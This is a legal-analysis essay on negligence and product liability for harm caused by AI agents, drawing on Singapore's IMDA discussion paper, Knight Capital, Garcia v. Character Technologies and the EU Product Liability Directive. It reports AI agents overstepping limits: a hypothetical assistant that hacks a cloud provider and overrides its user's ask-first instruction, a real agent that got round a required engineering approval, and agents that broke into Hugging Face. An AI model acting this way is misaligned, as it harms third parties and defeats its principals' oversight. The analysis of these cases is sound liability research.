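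Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) put this question to a working group of more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and industry, which met between March and May 2026. The group distinguished between the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it happens. A duty of care generally requires a foreseeable risk that the agent will harm someone. A claimant can recover damages only for foreseeable types of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The manner generally does not have to be foreseeable, so a defendant can be liable even if the agent caused the harm in a way nobody expected.

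The discussion paper gives the example of a company that deploys a trading agent. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee financial losses from bad trades. The example is strained, because theft takes other people's money, while bad trades mostly lose the company's own. The paper concedes that the line between the type of harm and the manner in which it happens can be fine. The line is clearer in the refund example. Anyone who files refund claims in bulk can foresee that a retailer may pay a false one, whether the claim is false because of a misread date or an invented purchase.

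Some members of the group went further and argued that agents are so well known for unexpected behaviour that their unpredictability is foreseeable. On this view, an operator that gives an agent more freedom accepts the risk. But expecting trouble in general does not identify a type of harm, and the operator may still not know which precaution to take. Some precautions, however, such as a cap on the number of requests, protect against errors that nobody has imagined.

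Abungu reaches a similar position from American law, where a claim can fail for lack of foreseeability at three stages: duty, breach and proximate cause (whether the harm is too remote from the carelessness). Judges decide whether there is a duty, and in most states they consider foreseeability in deciding. Many examine the particular facts, so an unusual chain of events can end the case before a jury hears it. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from this stage. Abungu proposes that judges in other states ask only whether the harm belongs to a broad category, such as physical injury from an agent's malfunction, and leave the details to the jury.

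The justification is that developers make agents opaque through what Abungu calls "abstraction choices", favouring performance over systems that people can interpret. Abungu argues that it would be unfair to let them escape liability because of unpredictability they chose. Abungu covers only personal injury claims against developers, but the reasoning carries over quite well to an operator that chose to run 40,000 requests unattended. Abungu's other argument, that the law gives special protection to life and health, does not help a retailer that has lost money.

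*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes to base liability on why the AI failed, which would require developers to record the provenance of their workflows. The retailer could use such records to learn why 800 requests were false. The records would be less useful for deciding whether the claims firm should have limited the damage, because a firm can cap a run without knowing what might go wrong.

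### Alice and the midnight booking

The Singapore working group tested its ideas on a hypothetical consumer named Alice. She uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y, whose terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users are responsible for what it does. Alice lets the agent read a document that contains her card details and is stored with a cloud company called Z. She tells the agent to ask her before it takes any high-impact action.

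Alice asks the agent to book a popular class that opens for registration at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in causes more downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent labels the hack a high-impact action but goes ahead because Alice is asleep and the class might fill up.

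The group asked what each party could reasonably have done with what it controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed any remaining weaknesses. Company Y could have tested the agent for the same problems and supplied features for human approval. Alice only had to act as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had already told the agent to ask first. Reasonable care might also include monitoring the agent, but the group recognised that doing so constantly would heavily burden a person who uses an assistant to save time.

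The agent's reasoning also bears on causation. If the agent considered Alice's instruction and overrode it, a more carefully worded instruction might have made no difference, in which case her failure to write one did not cause the harm. The group warned, however, that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain why it acted.

The claims firm has much less excuse than Alice. It runs the agent for profit, chose the volume and can assign staff to the work. IMDA's paper lists using an agent for the wrong job and failing to test it periodically among the mistakes an operator can make. Alice had no chance to interrupt her agent because it did its damage in a single act, but the claims firm could have looked at the first hundred requests and stopped the rest.

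### Precautions for a large run

When an agent handles many requests, the most useful precautions apply to the whole run, because they take hardly any more work as the number of requests grows. The examples below use the claims firm's figures.

| Precaution | What the firm could do | What it would limit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | File 1.4 requests a second instead of 67 | The outage | Errors still add up slowly |
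| Staged release | File 40 requests, then 400, then 4,000, with a check after each stage | A fault in every request, which would cost $2,000 at the first stage and $2 million in a full run | Misses faults that appear only in unusual cases |
| Spending cap | Stop the agent when the day's claims reach $100,000 | The total loss from any cause | Stops honest claims too |
| Sampling | Check 300 requests a day at random | Common errors, since a 2% error rate would put about six in the sample | Has a 97% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 error |
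| Alarm | Alert staff when retailers reject more claims than usual | Errors that continue after the first signs of trouble | Useless if nobody responds |
| Stop control | Let one employee halt every copy of the agent | Further harm, since each minute of delay lets out 4,000 requests | Cannot recall requests already sent |
| Narrow permissions | Let the agent read purchase records but not edit them | Acts outside the job | Does not prevent mistakes within the job |

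The firm should build these limits into software that the agent cannot change. A server that refuses any request after the 500th is a stronger precaution than an instruction to file no more than 500. IMDA's paper describes a real agent that fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step.

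Testing has to grow with volume as well. If 1,000 test requests produce no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.3%. In a run of 40,000, that still allows for up to 120 false requests.

A lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, shows how a court might respond to the lack of a staged release. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective software update that caused an outage. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, in Georgia, let Delta Air Lines try to prove gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness. According to Gizmodo, she relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. Delta still has to prove that allegation, but the same reasoning applies to the claims firm, which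 could have tried its instruction on a few requests before applying it to thousands.

### Why people cannot approve every act

Having a person approve each request, the most obvious precaution, is impractical. A clerk who costs $200 for an eight-hour day costs $1 for every 2.4 minutes. Each request carries an expected loss of $1, so a review longer than 2.4 minutes would cost more than it could save. If each review took two minutes, the firm would need 167 reviewers to approve 40,000 requests in a day, which would cost about $33,000. Once the four daily checks have cut the expected loss to about six cents a request, the formula justifies only nine seconds of a reviewer's time.

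Nobody can properly compare a receipt with a purchase record in nine seconds. Reviewers who see one false request among 800 are also likely to start approving out of habit. A firm that required approval under these conditions would have a signature for every request but little protection, and a court should give the signatures little weight.

Kolt's doubts about monitoring apply here. Monitoring agents at this speed is expensive, and some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard for anyone to evaluate. He cites three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who point out that it is circular to ask humans to supervise systems built to outperform them. Close supervision also defeats the purpose of using an agent, since the claims firm bought the software to avoid hiring clerks and would have to pay 167 people to watch it.

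Other AI agents could do the monitoring instead. They can keep up, but Kolt warns that they are open to the same failures, and that relying on them could make a failure more damaging. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might misread the same receipts. Kolt adds that monitoring only identifies problems, so the operator still needs a way to stop the agent.

Kolt objects to relying on human oversight alone. The Singapore group suggested a graduated approach in which people authorise significant decisions, while software handles routine ones and refers exceptions to staff. At the claims firm, a person might approve the instruction, the first 40 requests and any increase in the daily cap, because all the later requests depend on these few decisions.

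### Knight Capital and the market access rule

American securities law already imposes duties of this kind on some operators of fast software. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong at Knight Capital, which accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares and was the first company to face enforcement under the rule.

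Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 remained on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

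Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with the old code. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, 212 small customer orders activated the code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. It lost over $460 million, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted it.

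Senior staff could see the unwanted shares piling up, but the monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. The account that held the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they passed the limit in less than a second. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its engineers tried removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way.

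The market access rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a settlement, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

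These requirements would suit the claims firm. It could set a daily limit that the agent cannot exceed, block second claims for the same order, and name a manager who must certify that the controls work. A limit on total orders works even if no one predicts or understands the error, so it hardly matters that Knight's program followed fixed rules and an AI agent does not.

The case also shows that releasing software in stages does not help if nobody verifies the stages. Knight had introduced its new software over several days without doing so. It had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in live trading, but it responded by fixing only that particular problem. An operator that has had one such failure would find it hard to persuade a court that the next one was unforeseeable.

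The rule has two limitations as a model for negligence. It binds only registered brokers, so a court could use it only as evidence of what a careful operator can do. It also provides no compensation, although Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of shares and left some other traders worse off. But most of the loss fell on Knight, which gave it a strong reason to be careful even without a regulator. The claims firm's false requests cost other people money, so the case for imposing a duty on that firm is stronger.

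### Purely financial loss

The retailer could prove all of this and still lose its $60,000 claim for the outage because of the economic loss rule.

One version of the rule applies between parties to a contract, who are expected to settle their risks in the contract. Delta is seeking about $500 million, but its contract with CrowdStrike excluded indirect losses and, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, may cap liability at a few million dollars. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that Judge Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule, noting that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid it. Delta kept its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass.

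That reasoning does not apply to the retailer, which had no contract with the claims firm. The main obstacle to its claim is the version of the rule that applies between strangers. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), part of a building in Manhattan collapsed and the city closed the surrounding streets. A delicatessen that closed for five weeks as a result sued the building's owners for its lost income. New York's highest court rejected the claim because the delicatessen's own property was undamaged. The Supreme Court of California reached a similar result in 2019 for businesses near a leaking gas storage facility.

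New Jersey's highest court has been more generous to plaintiffs. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak forced an airline to leave its terminal at Newark airport for 12 hours. The court let the airline sue for its financial losses if the defendants had particular reason to foresee such losses to an identifiable group that included the airline.

The retailer has a better case than the delicatessen or the airline, because the agent sent all 40,000 requests to the retailer itself. Its claim should have a good chance in New Jersey but a poor one in New York. Machine scale strengthens the usual argument for the rule, since one fault in a popular agent could cost thousands of businesses money and expose its operator to claims with no obvious limit. A court could respond by allowing claims only from those at whom the agent directed its acts. The retailer could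 then recover, but its suppliers and disappointed shoppers could not.

Other torts may avoid the obstacle. Trespass to chattels could cover the outage. The retailer might claim negligent misrepresentation for the $40,000 in false refunds. That tort covers careless false statements made in the course of business to someone who relies on them. Many courts restrict it to defendants who supply information professionally or have a special relationship with the victim, and a firm demanding refunds may not meet either condition.

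Since *Spandeck Engineering* (2007), Singapore's courts have applied the same test for a duty of care to every kind of damage, including financial loss. They ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough, and whether policy reasons count against a duty. In Alice's case, the working group doubted that Company Y was close enough to Z, because a duty to Z might amount to a duty to the whole world. A possible answer was that companies intend agents for use at scale and are often expected to keep them secure. The claims firm is much closer to the retailer than Y was to Z, because it chose to send its requests to the retailer.

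### Harm that remains after reasonable care

A firm can take reasonable care and still cause large losses. After its four checks, the claims firm would still file about 50 false requests a day, costing retailers $2,500 a day, or $625,000 over a year of 250 working days. A clerk working without any checks would cost them $10,000 a year. The retailers could not recover any of the $625,000 in negligence, because a fifth check would cost more than it saved.

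The Singapore group arrived at the same difficulty in a different way. In Alice's case, the agent might have hacked Z even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

IMDA's paper suggests considering whether the parties who bear the risk also receive the benefits. On that test, the claims firm should pay for such losses, because the retailer gets nothing from the speed of the firm's work. One argument for leaving the losses with the victims is that the law does not make careful drivers pay for every accident. But drivers expose one another to roughly the same risk and all benefit from being allowed to drive, whereas the retailer sends no agents to the claims firm.

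Negligence law also does little to limit the number of requests. If the firm filed half as many with the same care, it would halve the remaining loss. But courts usually ask how carefully a defendant acted, and seldom whether it should have done less. Strict liability would make the firm count the remaining loss from each additional request as a cost of filing it.

The remaining expected loss will shrink if precautions become cheaper. If each check cost $200 instead of $2,000, the formula would require seven checks, and the expected loss would fall to about $310 a day. An error also becomes foreseeable once the operator has seen it in its rejected claims, so the operator cannot keep calling the same mistake an accident.

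## When the developer answers for a defective agent

Even if a claims firm is careful, retailers would still lose $625,000 a year that they could not recover in negligence. Product liability might let them recover these losses, because it does not always require proof of carelessness and it applies to the system provider and the model developer.

The retailer would have to prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective and that the law covers this type of loss. In the United States the claim would probably fail on the last point, because product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and the retailer has lost only money. The tests for a defect are still worth applying, because the same agent could overload a hospital's booking system as easily as a shop's website, and the law would generally cover a patient's injury.

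### Manufacture, design and warning

American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design, such as one bottle in thousands that has a crack. The seller is strictly liable for this kind of defect, however careful the factory was. A design defect is present in every unit, as when all cars of one model have a fuel tank that ruptures in slow collisions. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger or how to avoid it.

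Copies of a program are identical, so software seldom has manufacturing defects in the usual sense. Most faults in an agent are in every copy, which makes them design defects. The law on design defects is less strict than its reputation. Ramakrishnan points out that the main rules on design and warnings are close to negligence in substance.

Suppose the system provider shipped the claims firm's agent with no limit on how fast it could act, and the agent sent its 40,000 requests in ten minutes. Every customer received the same agent, so the retailer would have to argue that the design was defective.

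### Consumer expectations, and risk against utility

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works poorly for the retailer because the consumer is the claims firm, which bought the agent for its speed. The retailer never chose the agent and had no expectations of it.

Ramakrishnan shows how this focus on the buyer can defeat a bystander's claim. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of fertiliser that they said had gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect, even though they were suing as bystanders.

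The other test weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant must prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The defendant then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. Many other states put the burden on the claimant, who has to identify a reasonable alternative design.

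For the missing speed limit, an alternative is easy to describe. The provider could have set the agent to 1.4 requests a second by default and let customers raise the limit deliberately. Suppose this would have cost $20,000 to build and test. If the provider has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of crashing someone's website at a cost of $60,000, the expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.01 × $60,000 = $600,000 a year

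The main disadvantage is that the refund job would take eight hours instead of ten minutes. That delay hardly matters for refunds, and a customer with an urgent job could change the setting, so on these figures the design is defective.

The false requests are harder to fit into the test. Ramakrishnan explains that developers discover a model's behaviour through an automated search instead of designing it line by line. If the model misreads a date format, nobody chose that behaviour over a safer one. The retailer's real complaint may be that the developer tested too little before release, and asking a jury about "an alternative design" is a confusing way to raise it.

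A warning would do little for the retailer, because it would go to the claims firm. It might not protect the provider either, because under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability, a seller that could reasonably have removed a danger from the design cannot simply warn about it instead. But a warning would weaken the claims firm's position if the firm had read that the agent had no speed limit and ran it at full speed anyway.

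### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

These tests apply only if the agent is a product. Courts have traditionally treated software as a service, and according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it was unclear in March 2026 whether courts would extend strict product liability to language models.

The leading case so far concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became absorbed in conversations on the Character.AI app and died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida refused to dismiss the case.

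Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Judge Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as a holding that such chatbots are products. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* limits that holding to defects in the app's design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after the ruling. Winston & Strawn's account is closest to the judge's words. The parties later settled, so no jury considered whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

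Her distinction would help a claimant who complains about what an agent did. Sending 67 requests a second expresses no idea, so the missing speed limit is plainly a design issue. The false refund requests are a less certain case because they are statements, which a provider might call expression. The claimant could answer that the defect is the agent's misreading of purchase records, which happened before it wrote anything.

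### Rulings since *Garcia*

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents *Garcia* as an extension of earlier social media cases that examined particular design features. Those cases conflict. Ramakrishnan cites two 2023 decisions from California. In one, a federal judge accepted that certain features of social media platforms could be products. In the other, a state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product.

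In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict does not settle whether such features are products, because a negligence claim does not require the defendant to have sold a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for treating them as products but acknowledges that California courts have yet to decide the question.

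The largest group of AI cases is in the same state. In the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy signed an order on 3 February coordinating lawsuits against OpenAI from several counties. The proceeding's name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review counts twelve cases, in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They also allege that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety tests.

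Two federal cases are also at an early stage. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. In a procedural ruling, he rejected an argument that a parallel case in state court should end the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

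These claimants allege death or injury following conversations with a chatbot. A retailer suing over an agent's requests would have to persuade a court to extend the cases to software that acts on strangers and to purely financial loss. The first extension is easier, since an agent that damages things resembles an ordinary machine more than a chatbot does. Congress could settle by statute whether AI is a product, as the proposed AI LEAD Act would.

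### The new European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention AI systems and state that software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

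An agent already on sale by then stays under the old rules at first. But the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification comes from an update or the system's own continuous learning. A provider that keeps upgrading its agent will therefore probably bring it under the new rules before long.

A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but judges must consider what the public at large may expect, so a bystander's safety counts. They must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

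Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. The defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers usually keeps that control. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and that could include the developer of the model inside the agent. If the claims firm substantially modified the agent outside the provider's control, the firm would become liable as a manufacturer.

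The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
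- The damage results from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The court then presumes the defect, and can presume the causal link on the same basis. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. This lower standard of proof may be the directive's most useful provision for a claimant whose case involves a model that nobody can fully explain.

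### What the retailer could not recover in Europe

If the claims firm's agent had flooded a European retailer, the retailer would recover nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, so a company has no right to compensation at all. A shopkeeper who trades under her own name is a natural person, but her losses are still of the wrong type. The directive covers these kinds of damage:

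| Damage | Covered? | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | None |
| Damage to private property | Yes | None |
| Damage to property used only for business | No | None, though a ruined server would fall here |
| Loss or corruption of data not used professionally | Yes | None |
| Loss of business data | No | None, though a ruined order database would fall here |
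| Purely financial loss | No | $40,000 in false refunds and $60,000 from the outage |

The shopkeeper would have to rely on national law. French law does not generally exclude purely financial loss from claims based on fault. German negligence law generally protects only listed interests, such as health and property, so her claim would be much harder in Germany.

The directive is more useful to consumers, particularly when an agent does a little damage to many of them. Suppose an agent for tidying home computers deletes the family photographs on 10,000 machines, and each owner spends €100 restoring them. The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500, so none of the owners could have recovered anything under it, even if a court had treated photographs as property. The new directive has no such threshold, and the provider would owe the owners €1 million in total.

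Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to pass its own law carrying out the directive. Germany's justice ministry began that process with a draft bill in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, victims there remain under the law based on the 1985 directive, because a directive does not by itself create obligations for private companies. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the new directive as far as the law's wording allows. Anyone bringing a claim therefore needs to check the national act and the date it took effect.

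### One fix or a thousand

The best argument for making developers pay is economic. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents built on a model that misreads one date format, and the fault would cost each firm's victims $40,000 before anyone noticed. The developer could find and correct the fault for $1 million. Or each firm could spend $5,000 on a check that catches 90% of the errors, which would leave $4,000 of harm per firm.

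| | The developer corrects the model | Every operator adds a check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixes | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cost of each fix | $1 million | $5,000 |
| Total cost of fixing | $1 million | $5 million |
| Harm that remains | None | $4 million |
| Total | $1 million | $9 million |

With N operators, the second approach costs N × ($5,000 + $4,000), so the developer's fix is cheaper once there are more than 111 operators. Each operator could still be negligent for leaving out the check, because spending $5,000 would have prevented $36,000 of harm. If courts looked only at operators, they could encourage 1,000 firms to buy an expensive remedy for a fault that one company could have removed.

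The figures depend on the developer being able to find the fault and correct it without making the model worse at something else. The developer is better placed than any single operator to find it, because errors that look like bad luck to each operator form a pattern when the developer sees the reports together. But it will see the pattern only if operators report the errors.

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the developer is usually the "least cost avoider", the economists' term for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. He reasons that the developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost through the price it charges. An agent's complexity strengthens the argument, because few others can detect its defects, let alone repair them.

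### Agents as ordinary products

Herbosch concludes that today's agents resemble traditional products more than most people assume. Developers can still be expected to train an agent on adequate data, guard against known risks and make it as accurate as reasonably possible, even though it may be unpredictable and opaque. He would therefore adjust existing law instead of replacing it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further and warns that statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to become outdated and to favour the largest companies.

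Herbosch's boldest adjustment is to treat a fault that comes from poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. Courts would normally treat such a fault as a design defect, with a test close to negligence. Under his approach, victims of the 50 false requests a day that remain after the claims firm's four checks could have a defendant where negligence gives them none, if the law covered their type of loss.

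It is hard to decide when training data is poor. Anyone can measure how a cracked bottle differs from its design, but developers have no comparable specification for training data. Almost any mistake a model makes might have been rarer with better data. Unless courts set a standard for adequate data, they would either make developers liable for nearly every error or return to asking what data a reasonable developer would have collected.

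He also borrows a solution from medical malpractice. When a doctor's carelessness may or may not have cost a patient a recovery, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. This would help 800 retailers that each received one false request. If poor testing had doubled the agent's error rate from 1% to 2%, each could recover half of its $50 loss:

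800 × $50 × 0.5 = $20,000

That is the cost of the additional errors, which makes this a good rule for harm at machine scale. American courts have mostly confined the rule to medical cases, so a retailer would be asking a court to extend it considerably.

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues that users should answer for relying on an AI tool to the extent that they can judge the risk, as a doctor can when she knows the tool's error rate. If developers were liable for those decisions too, they might withhold imperfect tools that do a lot of good in competent hands. Herbosch adds that victims differ in their control, and contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling her. The retailer is like the patient, and the claims firm is like the doctor because it can measure its error rate.

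Herbosch's comparison with products may not last. *Liability for AI Agents* covers only systems that perform specific, targeted tasks, while Ramakrishnan writes about models that can work as programmers, researchers or sales staff. A defect is much harder to define in a system with no fixed purpose. Herbosch accepts that courts may need to pay more attention to the agent's own behaviour as AI advances.

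### Five levels of autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) suggests moving liability from users to developers by degrees, following the model of British law on self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim of an accident caused by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a 2024 act, the company that obtained authorisation for the car, rather than the person in the driving seat, answers for driving offences committed while the car is in control.

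Soder and colleagues rate agents from 1 to 5 by how general their work is, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can use outside tools. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains mainly liable. At level 5, it decides and acts largely by itself, and more of the liability falls on the developer. "Developer" here includes the system provider, and the two would often be liable together, so a victim would not have to work out which of them controlled the faulty part.

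The level at which liability starts to shift away from the user is uncertain. The paper's summary places it at level 3, but the main text places it at level 4. The claims firm's agent probably belongs near the boundary between those levels, because the firm decided when to run it and for what purpose, while the agent decided how to fill in each request.

The scale might encourage better design. If developers faced the heaviest liability for level 5 agents, they would have a reason to sell agents that, for example, ask for approval before spending money. But Soder and colleagues warn that users who can escape liability by giving up control may deploy the most autonomous agent available and stop paying attention. They would therefore keep some responsibility with users even at level 5. They also point out that Britain authorises self-driving cars before they go on the road, while nobody certifies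 agents that way.

Autonomy is also different from volume. A level 2 agent that submits 40,000 forms exactly as instructed can do more damage than a level 5 agent that plans one holiday. A court that relied on the autonomy scale alone would hold the user liable for the first loss and the developer for the second. That seems right in these two cases, but only because the user happened to choose the volume.

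### What operators control

The main objection to holding the developer responsible is that the customer chooses how to use the agent. Two firms can buy the same agent, and one may send a retailer's website 40 requests a day while the other sends 40,000 in ten minutes and crashes it. The developer does not know how much traffic that website can take or whether the firm's customer list is accurate. If it were liable for every such loss, it would have to investigate its customers' businesses or charge careful customers for the damage that careless ones do.

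This objection is stronger for the outage than for the false requests. The calculation with 1,000 operators depends on a fault that they all share and the developer can remove, whereas each operator decides its own volume. But a provider that hosts the agent can see how fast it works and often earns more as the volume rises. The provider can reasonably set a default limit, even if it cannot know the right limit for every job.

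### Where product law does not reach

Ramakrishnan objects that product liability leaves out much of what developers do, because it applies only to the commercial sale or distribution of products. If a developer stores a model carelessly and an employee steals it, the developer has not commercially sold or distributed it. The developer also hasn't done so if it lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking who works there, and the tester's staff misuse it.

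The most important gap in product liability is probably internal use. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother until the stranger attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim, because nobody sold or distributed the model. OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in internal use. The European directive may cover more cases, because it also applies to products that a business puts into service without selling them first. However, a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it.

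Product liability is also a poor fit for openly released models, which anyone can download. It almost certainly does not apply if the developer has no commercial motive, but a court might treat the release as commercial distribution if the developer meant it to promote its other products. The European directive similarly excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

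Courts could extend the American rules to non-commercial releases. But everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who put a downloaded model into a free app might become liable along with the company that trained it.

He also thinks that attention to the finished product can distract jurors from how the developer behaved. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious use and its employees review the flags. The number of employees needed depends on how good the software is. A jury in a negligence case can consider the two together, but in a design defect case it would have to separate them. Claimants can often plead both negligence and defective design, but a finding on one may determine the other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of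 defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems, because a test that reveals a danger becomes evidence against them. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse in one respect, since any evidence that the model caused harm is then more costly to the developer. For example, a developer that provides a model over the internet keeps records that could link the model to a cyberattack. If the developer releases the model for download instead, victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. The riskier release could therefore be cheaper for the developer under strict liability. Under negligence, the developer also risks a jury finding that the release was careless.

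### Ramakrishnan's preferred rule

Ramakrishnan would therefore rely mainly on negligence, with two changes. The first is a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime, such as fraud, if a comparable human did it. Victims could recover damages even if they had lost only money.

He argues that the developer of a fraudulent agent deserves different treatment from the accountants in *Ultramares*, because the developer made the agent and its tendency to deceive. The closest precedent he finds is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let the victim of a banker's fraud sue the banker's employer for negligent supervision, even though the loss was purely financial. The court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud.

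The second change would help victims prove negligence. Under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer negligence from certain accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for an AI model that clearly malfunctions, either by doing something that would be seriously unlawful for a human or by violating a clear expectation of safety. The victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong, though the jury could still find for the developer.

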